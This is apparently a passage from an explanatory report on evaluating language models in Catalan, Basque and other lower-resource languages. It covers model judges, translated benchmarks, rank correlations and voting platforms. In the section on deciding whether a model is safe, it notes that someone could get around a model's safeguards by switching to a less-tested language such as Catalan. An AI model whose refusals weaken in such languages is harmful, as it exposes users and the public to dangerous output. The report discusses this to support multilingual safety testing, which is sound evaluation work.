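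The judge's average score for the six post-trained models was 76.5 in English, 72.2 in Spanish, 69.1 in Catalan, 67.1 in Galician and 55.1 in Basque. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had expected larger differences. The gap varied widely between models. Gemma 2 9B scored 4.7 points lower in Catalan than in English, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 16.4 points lower.

A multiple-choice version of the test would have missed most of this. It measures how much probability a model assigns to the true answers, and the average score was 57.7 in English and 57.1 in Catalan. Its scores also agreed with people's judgments much less than the judge's did.

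#### When people and the judge are both misleading

In the last row of the table, both people and the judge rated Llama 3 70B, before post-training, far more truthful in Catalan than in English. This is because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the model gave uninformative answers of this kind much more often in Catalan. A separate judge rated 95.8% of its English answers informative, but only 74.5% of its Catalan ones. When people and the judge both follow a rule that rewards evasive answers, their agreement doesn't make the scores reliable.

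A yes/no verdict on truthfulness also doesn't measure how well a model explains its answer. Gemma 2 27B, the most truthful model on average, wrote longer answers in English than in the other languages, and its English answers explained more about each misconception.

The quality of the translation made little difference. Replacing the professional translations with ones by Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the average Catalan score from 69.1 to 69.3. On average, about 100 of the 817 results changed in each comparison, often because a synonym led the model to give a false answer, but the changes went in both directions. The content of the questions mattered more. The translators had kept the questions' American setting so that all the versions would match, and models did much better on the 288 questions that don't depend on a place or time than on the other 529.

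### Finer judgements in Basque and other languages

Model judges have done worse at rating how good an answer is than at deciding whether it is true. In *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, Ponce, Gete and colleagues (2026) studied this in Basque using Just-Eval, a collection of tests that cover separate aspects of an answer's quality. They corrected its machine translation by hand and added a category for grammar and for whether the answer stays in the right language.

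The model judges' scores correlated fairly poorly with people's scores and with one another. Ponce and colleagues also measured agreement among their human raters, because they thought it an open question whether people can reliably judge such fine distinctions. If people can't, unreliable human scores may partly explain the poor correlation between people and the judges. But they wouldn't explain why the judges also disagreed with one another, and the researchers conclude that Basque needs its own judge models.

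This result seems worse than the kappa of 0.60 for truthfulness in Basque, probably because the tasks differ. Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained their judge to answer a single yes/no question. A kappa of 0.75 for truthfulness in Catalan is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess the tone of a Catalan letter.

Several studies that Doğruöz and colleagues reviewed show a similar pattern. When DeepSeek-V3 marked legal headnotes, which summarise court decisions, its marks correlated with lawyers' marks at 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete matters, such as which articles of law the headnote cited, but at 0.07 on clarity and coherence. In another study, GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.42 on whether a text made assumptions about gender, but only 0.03 on the text's overall quality.

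Model judges can also do poorly on specialised subjects. In one reviewed study, Niculae and colleagues used Google's Gemma models, including a medical version, to judge exchanges between doctors and patients in Romanian, a Romance language like Catalan but with far more speakers. The researchers compared the judges with experts on 100 exchanges and found that ordinary judges did poorly until optimised for the task.

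Comparing two answers seems to be easier for a model judge than scoring one. In a study of Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, GPT-4's average kappa with people was 0.49 for pairwise comparison and 0.31 for pointwise scoring. Its ranking of whole models was closer to people's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76, meaning it put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order as people did. A judge can misjudge many answers and still rank models well, as long as its mistakes don't favour one model over another.

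### Training a judge for the language

One remedy is to train a model specifically for judging. Zubiaga and colleagues did this in English, Spanish and Basque with 100,000 marked answers that they translated from English. One of the models they started from was Latxa, the version of Llama that the HiTZ Center had adapted to Basque.

They then tested the judges on two collections. In RECON, GPT-4o wrote answers intended to deserve each mark from 1 to 5, and the intended mark counts as correct. The training set's developers used much the same method. In FLASK, three people marked each answer. The figures below are correlations (Pearson's r) between each judge's marks and the reference marks, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

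| Judge | RECON, Spanish | RECON, Basque | FLASK, Spanish | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, trained to judge | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained to judge | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

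Training a judge works very well on RECON but much less well when the judge is compared with marks that people gave. On RECON, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5.2 in Basque, and the larger trained model beats it in both languages. Against the human marks, training helped the small model a little and made the large one worse, and GPT-5.2 was well ahead of both. The paper gives different figures for some models in different tables, but the large model gets worse on FLASK whichever figures one uses.

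The large model seems to have learned the scoring patterns in its training set. With each round of training, it gave more answers the top mark of 5. It got slightly better at judging whether an answer was concise and readable, but worse at judging its logic and factual accuracy. The small model had less ability to lose because it was a weaker judge before training.

M-Prometheus is an open judge built for several languages. It did better than the older Prometheus 2 on RECON, particularly in Basque, but worse on FLASK in both languages. On this evidence, building a judge for several languages doesn't make it agree better with people.

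For FLASK, people scored the original English answers, and the researchers then machine-translated those answers and kept the scores. The results therefore don't include any Basque speaker's judgment of a Basque answer. GPT-5.2's correlation with the human scores was 0.68 in English and 0.61 in Basque, and some of that drop may be because translation made some answers worse but their scores didn't change.

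A version of Latxa trained on English marks reached a correlation of 0.76 in Basque on RECON, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary Llama trained on Basque marks. A developer who wants a Catalan judge may therefore do better to start with a model that is already good at Catalan, even if the only marked examples are in English. Training on all three languages together raised the small judges' average correlation from 0.72 to 0.77 in Basque and from 0.77 to 0.79 in Spanish, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79 in English. All of these figures come from RECON, so they may not carry over to the marks that people give.

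### Splitting the verdict into criteria

Another remedy changes how the judge reaches its verdict. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to work in a new language without any marked examples in that language. The judge decides whether an answer or summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports it.

First, a model lists the general concepts that matter for the task, such as accuracy and attribution, and writes several questions in English about each. The judge answers every question about a text with a mark from 1 to 10. Averaging the marks for each concept gives a short list of numbers for the text. A small neural network learns from English examples which lists belong to faithful texts, then applies the same rule in other languages. The idea is that a low mark for attribution means about the same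 in Spanish as in English, even if the judge's overall verdicts vary.

Sheth and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful texts a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful texts it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. The results below are for Qwen3 235B.

| Texts and language | Simple instructions (%) | Criteria, trained on English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from documents, Spanish | 77.5 | 80.0 |
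| Answers from documents, French | 77.5 | 84.3 |
| News summaries, Spanish | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| News summaries, French | 74.3 | 82.4 |
| News summaries, Swahili | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| News summaries, Burmese | 70.2 | 67.7 |

The method helped in Spanish and French, the closest of these languages to Catalan. Burmese was the exception, and Sheth and colleagues suggest that the reason may be its script or a shortage of Burmese training text. Asking the judge more questions about a text won't help much if it can't read the text well.

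It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from splitting up the verdict. Averaged over the non-English languages, the method gained 4.9 points on answers and 4.8 on summaries. Two earlier checklist methods, which also split the verdict, gained between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Much of the rest probably comes from the English examples, which the judge with simple instructions didn't have. That is still good news for languages like Catalan, because marked English examples are easy to find. The method costs more to run because the judge answers a list of questions about every text, and it has been shown to work only for judging faithfulness, not writing quality.

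### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A developer can also use an imperfect judge and correct the result for its mistakes. Suppose a judge compares two chatbots' Catalan answers and picks system A in 60% of cases. People check a sample and find that the judge picks A in 90% of the cases where A's answer is better, but picks B in only 60% of the cases where B's is better.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that corrects estimates made with imperfect tests:

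true share = (observed share + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

Here q_A is the share of A's true wins that the judge labels correctly, and q_B is the same share for B. In the example, A's true share of wins is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, so system B is better even though the judge chose A more often.

Out of 100 cases, A truly wins 40, and the judge correctly gives it 36 of those. B truly wins the other 60, but the judge wrongly gives 24 of them to A. The judge therefore gives A 60 wins in total.

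The judge's error rates have to be measured in the language being tested. If the judge recognised 90% of both systems' wins in English, and the developer used those rates to correct the Catalan result, the formula would give 62.5% instead of 40% and A would still appear ahead. The method works even when the systems being tested are better or worse than those in the human-checked sample, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both groups. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections fail in that situation.

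The corrected figure in the example also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way with 200 human-checked comparisons, half of them won by each system. This is true even if the judge has compared an unlimited number of answers. The true share could be between 28% and 52%, so B may not be ahead. Bringing the upper end below 50% would take about 310 checked comparisons, or fewer if a larger share of them were cases that B won, because the judge makes most of its mistakes there.

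If the developer just counted how often people preferred A in the same 200 human verdicts, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the judge adds nothing in this example. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge that recognises both systems' wins equally well must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected result can be more precise than a count of human verdicts.

None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons. The main advantage of the correction is that a developer can reuse the human verdicts to test later models, whereas a direct count needs new verdicts each time.

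Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on six older chatbots in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result. The correction removed most of the bias for all six, and the true win rate fell within the 95% confidence interval 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so the method would often fail to distinguish two similar chatbots.

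### Where researchers check their judges

Checking whether model judges agree with native speakers requires human marks in the right language, and many studies don't have them. In the review by Doğruöz and colleagues, these marks were commonly missing from the 33 papers that used model judges on several languages or on lower-resource ones.

Twenty-three of the studies compared the model judge with people or with reference labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight didn't check it at all. Some of the 23 left out languages that needed checking. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. One of the eight studies that didn't check the judge used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, and defended the choice by citing earlier work on its multilingual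 ability.

The review's first recommendation is to validate a judge in every language where it will be used. Chung and Freienthal reached the same conclusion from their Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian conversations. In the Catalan study, the judge built on Llama 2 had a kappa of 0.71 in English but 0.20 in Basque, so anyone who checked it only in English would have approved it.

Doğruöz and colleagues also advise researchers to keep people involved, report how uncertain the results are, and describe the human raters. A rater may misjudge a text in an unfamiliar dialect. In Catalan, a model judge that agrees with readers in Barcelona might still mark down correct Valencian, and this could go unnoticed if the study doesn't report where its raters came from.

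Another recommendation is to keep using older automatic measures alongside model judges where reference texts exist. These measures are crude, but one that counts the letter sequences an answer shares with the reference can detect when the answer is in the wrong variety of a language, which a judge may miss. Doğruöz and colleagues would use a judge only when no existing measure works as well.

Their last recommendation is to test judges on culture and specialised subjects as well as on language. In the study of Indian languages, GPT-4 agreed with people less on answers that involved local culture. The Catalan version of TruthfulQA can't show whether the same happens in Catalan, because its questions cover the same subjects as the English ones, including what the law allows people to do to an American flag.

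## The view that English results are a good enough guide

Developers publish English scores for almost every new model, but Catalan scores are scarce and often appear after the model is out of date. Repeating the tests in Catalan would add little if models did equally well in both languages, or at least ranked in the same order. This is more plausible than it was in 2021, because the best models now do almost as well in many other languages as in English.

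### The best models lose very little

The testing company Artificial Analysis compares models in 16 languages, using an index that includes a shortened version of *Global MMLU*. In its *Benchmark multilingüe de modelos de IA*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 95 in English, 94 in Spanish and French, and an average of 93 across all the languages. The average includes Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba, in which one would expect a model to do worse than in Catalan.

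Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drops a little further, from 95 in English to an average of 92, so it makes about 60% more mistakes. Both companies have released stronger models since. Catalan isn't one of the 16 languages, and a translated test on which the best models score about 95 can't show much of a gap.

A harder test gives a similar result. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages, again without Catalan. The questions cover subjects such as law and science, and have ten answer options instead of the usual four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions and revised its translations, other models checked for errors, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the 36 models.

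| Model | English | Spanish | Italian | Afrikaans | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 80.7 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 74.9 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 71.8 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 46.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 71.5 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 35.2 |
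| Gemma 3 27B | 66.5 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 62.0 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 49.0 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 62.0 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 53.3 | 31.4 |

Afrikaans is probably the best stand-in for Catalan. It grew out of Dutch and has much less text, so models can also learn from a larger related language, as they can with Catalan. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1 do as well in Afrikaans as in English, so neither is likely to do much worse in Catalan on questions of this kind.

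Reasoning also seems to help more outside English. It raises Qwen3 32B's score by 3 points in English, 6.5 in Afrikaans and 10 in Swahili.

Some of the study's other figures are harder to trust. GPT-4o scored 59.9 in English but 68.6 in Spanish and only 45.8 in Japanese. InternLM3, a small model, got 2.2% right in Swahili, where random guessing would have given about 10%. Such scores suggest that the models often failed to answer in the expected format, which may explain part of the gap for weak models.

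### One general ability in Danish

Another argument for relying on English is that a good model may be good at everything. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, looked for such a general ability in Danish. They scored 83 models on eight tasks, including taking the Danish citizenship test, summarizing local news, and replying to people asking for advice on social media. Scores on each task ranged from 0 for the worst model to 100 for the best.

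They found that a single component accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. If the tasks had nothing in common, each would contribute an eighth of the variation, or 12.5%. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the share that one component explains is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With eight tasks, a share of 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between any two of them. The paper's headline figure of 95% comes from a different method, factor analysis, and appears to count only the variation that the tasks have in common.

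The wide range of models tested, from one with 124 million parameters to GPT-4, probably makes the general ability look stronger than it is. Reading, arithmetic and running speed would also look like one ability in a group of children aged 5 to 15, because all three improve with age. Three leading chatbots are much more alike, so their particular strengths matter more when choosing between them. DanskGPT-tiny Chat, a small model built for Danish, was also a clear exception. It wrote well but failed at knowledge and understanding.

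Even if a model has strong general ability in Danish, that may not be the ability that English tests measure. To check their Danish benchmark's ranking of models, Holm and colleagues asked Danish speakers to choose between answers from pairs of unnamed models, and collected 477 responses on 18 models. The benchmark had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the speakers' preferences, but only about 0.5 with two English leaderboards.

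This is weaker evidence for testing in Danish than it looks, because the English comparisons used only 12 and 15 models. Their 95% confidence intervals run from −0.2 to 0.8 and from 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the Danish speakers. The English leaderboards could be almost useless or nearly as good a guide as the Danish test.

### Predicting the score in Catalan

People use English scores to predict how well a model will do in another language or which of several models will do best, and to decide whether a model is fit or safe to use. A score can be good enough for one of these purposes but not for the others.

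English scores predict scores in other languages well only for the strongest models. On MMLU-ProX, Qwen3 32B without reasoning and Phi-4 both score about 72 in English, but in Spanish one scores about 69 and the other about 60. A developer who knew only the English score couldn't tell which to expect. The uncertainty is presumably at least as large in Catalan, which has less training text than Spanish.

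On the ten main tasks in *Leaderboard ODESIA*, from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, the best results average 0.61 in Spanish and 0.60 in English. The leaderboard also reports an average gap of 20% between the two languages, which is the most prominent figure for Spanish, but this does not mean that models score 20% lower in Spanish.

The 20% figure is adjusted for difficulty. ODESIA's Spanish and English texts were chosen and labelled in the same way, but they are different texts, so one dataset may be easier than the other. UNED's *FAQ Leaderboard* explains that the team first runs several simple learning algorithms that use no linguistic information. Their average score is the baseline, and a high baseline means the dataset is easy.

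The published figures fit this formula, where S and E are the best Spanish and English scores, and S₀ and E₀ are the baselines:

gap = 1 − (S − S₀) / (E − E₀)

The gap depends on how much the best model improves on the crude algorithms in each language. These examples come from UNED's *Leaderboard ODESIA v2*, though the best scores for disabilities are the same on both pages.

| Task | Spanish baseline | Best Spanish | English baseline | Best English | Gap |
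|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mentions of disabilities | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Detecting sexism | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 49% |
| Identifying propaganda techniques, in detail | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Identifying propaganda techniques, broadly | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.52 | −1% |

For disabilities, the best Spanish and English scores differ by only 0.01, yet the gap is 71% because the Spanish model improved on its baseline by 0.04 and the English model by 0.13. It's reasonable to give a model little credit for slightly beating an easy baseline, but the gap is unstable when the baseline is close to the best score. If the Spanish baseline were 0.73 instead of 0.75, the gap would fall by about 15 percentage points.

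The average is also uncertain. The 14 tasks on the current page have an average gap of 18%, not 20%, and range from −19% to 71%. Their spread implies a standard error of about 7 points, while UNED gives 4. The page also mentions a gap of over 200% on the hardest task, but no gap in its table is close to that size.

That figure is probably left over from an earlier formula. An older version of UNED's *Leaderboard ODESIA v2* gives a gap of 299% for identifying propaganda techniques in detail. The best Spanish score was then 0.26, which is 189% above baseline, and the best English score was 0.47, which is 488% above baseline. Subtracting the first percentage from the second gives 299%. The current formula would give a gap of 56% for the same scores.

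ODESIA keeps the test data for its main tasks private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. But most of the models it tests are small and old, and developers trained them further on each task, unlike the chatbots people use. Two of the newer models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored slightly higher on average in Spanish than in English on the main tasks before the adjustment. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much worse a current chatbot is in Spanish, and even weaker evidence for Catalan.

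### Predicting the order of models

A model's rank in another language is easier to predict from English results than its score is, and rank correlations between languages are often high. Even when the correlation is high, a developer who relies on English rankings can choose the wrong model.

Suppose ten models take a test in English, and the top four score 90, 89, 88 and 87. In Catalan, the English winner scores 76, the next three score 86, 85 and 84, and the other six keep their places. One model has dropped three places and three have risen by one, so the squared rank differences add up to 12, and Spearman's rank correlation (rho) is 1 − (6 × 12)/990, or 0.93. Even with this high correlation, a developer who picks the English winner for use in Catalan gets a model that scores 10 points below the best one.

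The rank correlation, rho, gives a swap at the bottom of the table the same weight as one at the top, but a developer choosing a model only cares about the top. A more useful measure is how many points the developer loses in the other language by choosing the model that scores best in English.

Across the 15 models for which Xuan and colleagues list detailed scores, the rank correlation with English is 0.93 for Spanish and 0.83 for Swahili. Qwen3 235B with reasoning scores highest in both English and Spanish, so a developer who chose it for its English results would also have the best of these models for Spanish. In Swahili, DeepSeek-R1 scores 4 points higher than Qwen3.

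But many organisations can't run a model that large, or don't want to pay for one. Among models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, Phi-4 scores highest in English, 5 points ahead of Gemma 3 27B. It is 3.4 points behind Gemma in Spanish and 17.6 points behind in Swahili. English results are therefore a worse guide for the buyers with the least money, such as the town councils whose choice of cheap models worries Abellà.

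Model rankings change more between languages on the Irish school exams. For the six models in the earlier comparison, the rank correlation between English and Irish is only 0.66. However, six models is a small sample, and Qwen2.5-VL's very low score in Irish accounts for much of the difference.

#### Rankings in Catalan, Irish and Basque

Volunteers and public bodies have begun to publish rankings for particular languages. Softcatalà, an association that makes free Catalan software and language tools, evaluated 19 models in Catalan. Noguera Martínez (2026), in *Ni GPT ni Claude*, reported in July that no GPT or Claude model ranked first.

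The result doesn't show that the order of models in Catalan differs from the order in English, though the title makes it sound like an upset. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash share the top score with Claude Opus 4.6 in Artificial Analysis' English results, so a Google model could come first in Catalan even if the order were the same. Testing whether the order carries over would require giving the same 19 models the same tasks in English.

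The same caution applies to a ranking in Irish. *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that a smaller Gemini model keeps beating its larger counterparts in Irish. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking areas, published the report and built the leaderboard with two universities and independent researchers. Gemini 3 Flash also beats the larger Gemini 3 Pro in English on Artificial Analysis' index, so a buyer who checked English results could avoid choosing badly on the assumption that the larger model is always better.

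In *Zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz*, the developer xezpeleta describes EvalEU, a ranking for Basque launched in May 2026. The HiTZ Center's Latxa had been the first open model with decent Basque, but newer general models such as Qwen and Gemma were catching up. xezpeleta wanted to know whether they had reached Latxa's level, and a few manual tests of each new release couldn't show that. English scores couldn't either, because Latxa's advantage comes from Basque text.

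EvalEU reuses existing Basque tests, so it has the same strengths and faults. At launch it covered only models that people can run on their own computers, so it couldn't yet show whether the best commercial chatbots in English were also the best in Basque. Its creator, xezpeleta, hopes to add commercial chatbots.

In *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local*, Softcatalà gives similar advice for Catalan, with the computer's memory as the main constraint. For 8 gigabytes, it recommends a compressed version of Qwen3.5 9B, or Gemma 3 4B as an alternative. Both are general models, not ones built for Catalan. This fits the mathematics and reading results, where general models have usually beaten specialist models. It also suggests that English results are at least a sensible way to draw up a shortlist.

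### Deciding that a model is fit or safe

Someone who chooses a model from a shortlist still has to determine whether it is good enough. Even a perfect prediction of its average score may not help, because the failures that matter can be rare.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 96% in Catalan. A three-point gap would look small on a reading test, but here it means the model complies with four times as many dangerous requests in Catalan. A person trying to get around the safeguards could switch to Catalan.

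English tests alone can't show that a model rarely fails in Catalan. If a model fails 1% of the time, its chance of passing n separate tests is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 300 tests. So it takes roughly 300 Catalan tests without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate in Catalan is below 1%. Thousands of successful tests in English reduce that number only if there is good reason to think the safeguards work equally well in both languages, which is in doubt.

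In 2025 the AI safety institutes of several countries jointly tested how well models' safeguards work in different languages. Holm and colleagues had already warned that bias and toxic output are more likely in languages that developers have tuned their models less for. These languages also have fewer tests, so the problems may go unnoticed. A Danish leaderboard that measures only ability could make this worse if people take a high rank as a sign that a model is safe.

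English tests can also miss problems in ordinary services. Abellà gives the example of a doctor who asks a clinical assistant how to treat a patient and gets an answer based on another country's health system. A model that passes an English medical exam might still make this mistake in Catalan. An English test also can't show whether a product will answer in Catalan at all, as the case of the WhatsApp chatbot shows.

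Abellà wants councils to write language requirements into their contracts. A supplier of an AI tool would have to provide an evaluation showing that it works as well in Catalan as in other languages. This is sensible because the supplier would have to produce the evidence instead of the council, but it depends on having tests that both sides accept.

### Asking Catalan speakers to vote

ArenaCat, a site that Softcatalà launched in November 2026, could provide such evidence. According to Diari de la Llengua's *Intel·ligència artificial en català amb caliu humà* (2026), a volunteer reads a task and two answers from different models, without knowing which models they are. The volunteer then picks the better answer, calls it a tie, or says that neither is good enough. The tasks are correcting, rephrasing, translating and writing texts.

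Voters judge whether the Catalan is correct and natural, whether the answer preserves the meaning, and whether it follows the instructions. They must first create an account and pass a five-minute language test. Softcatalà plans to publish an overall ranking and one for each type of task.

ArenaCat tests writing, which most Catalan benchmarks leave out. Voters won't catch every mistake, though, because many Catalan speakers use some Spanish-influenced forms themselves.

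The ranking's precision will depend on the number of votes. If one model's true win rate against another is 55%, it takes about 385 votes to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. At two minutes a vote, that's nearly 13 hours of volunteers' time for a single pair, and 19 models make 171 pairs.

Fortunately, votes on different pairs can support one another. Holm and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength s and assumes that

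P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 4:2:1. A should then beat C 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. ArenaCat could rank models this way with far fewer votes than it would need to compare every pair.

ArenaCat has no English component, so it can't measure the gap between a model's English and Catalan performance. The "neither" votes will at least show how often both answers were bad, which a win rate alone wouldn't show. But a voter who spends two minutes on a comparison is unlikely to check the facts in a long text, and ArenaCat's tasks aren't meant to test safety.

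If Softcatalà releases the individual votes, developers could also use them to check unreliable model judges, comparing each judge's choices with the votes to measure its error rates in Catalan. The platform is free software, according to Softcatalà's Josep M. Closa in *Softcatalà llança GarbellaVeus i ArenaCat* (VIA Empresa, 2026), so a group working on Galician or Basque could adapt it.

### Setting chatbots the official exams

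In February 2026, Accent Obert proposed giving the main chatbots the same exams that people in Catalan-speaking areas take, in cooperation with the bodies that run those exams. The exams would include tests from the end of primary and compulsory secondary school, university entrance exams, tests for official Catalan certificates, the driving theory test, and PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds.

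According to Ara's *The AI will undergo a selection process* (2026), the language exams would go up to C2, the highest level, and the results would produce a ranking. Accent Obert planned to hold the exams during 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The exams would test things that a translated benchmark can't. Genís Roca, Accent Obert's president, complained to Ara that AI "thinks in Wisconsin" and then translates into Catalan. A history or literature exam written for Catalan students would show whether he's right about a given model. People also know roughly what a pass in these exams means, but not what a score on MMLU-ProX means.

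But a pass means less for a model than for a person. Examiners assume that someone who can answer a sample of questions has learned the rest of the course. A model may have read the past papers and their answers online, so the fairest test would use new exams, given to the model soon after students sit them. The written papers would also need human markers, preferably ones who don't know which scripts came from a chatbot.

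One attempt at a short exam gives little information about a model's ability. If a test has 30 questions and allows three mistakes, a model that answers 85% of such questions correctly has about a one-in-three chance of passing, so a ranking based on a single sitting would partly reflect luck. Accent Obert could reduce the effect of luck by using many versions of the test and reporting scores as well as passes.

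Unlike most of the other exams, PISA could also measure a transfer gap, because countries translate it from shared source versions, one of them in English. The comparison would be fair only if someone checked the translations and the model hadn't been trained on the published questions.
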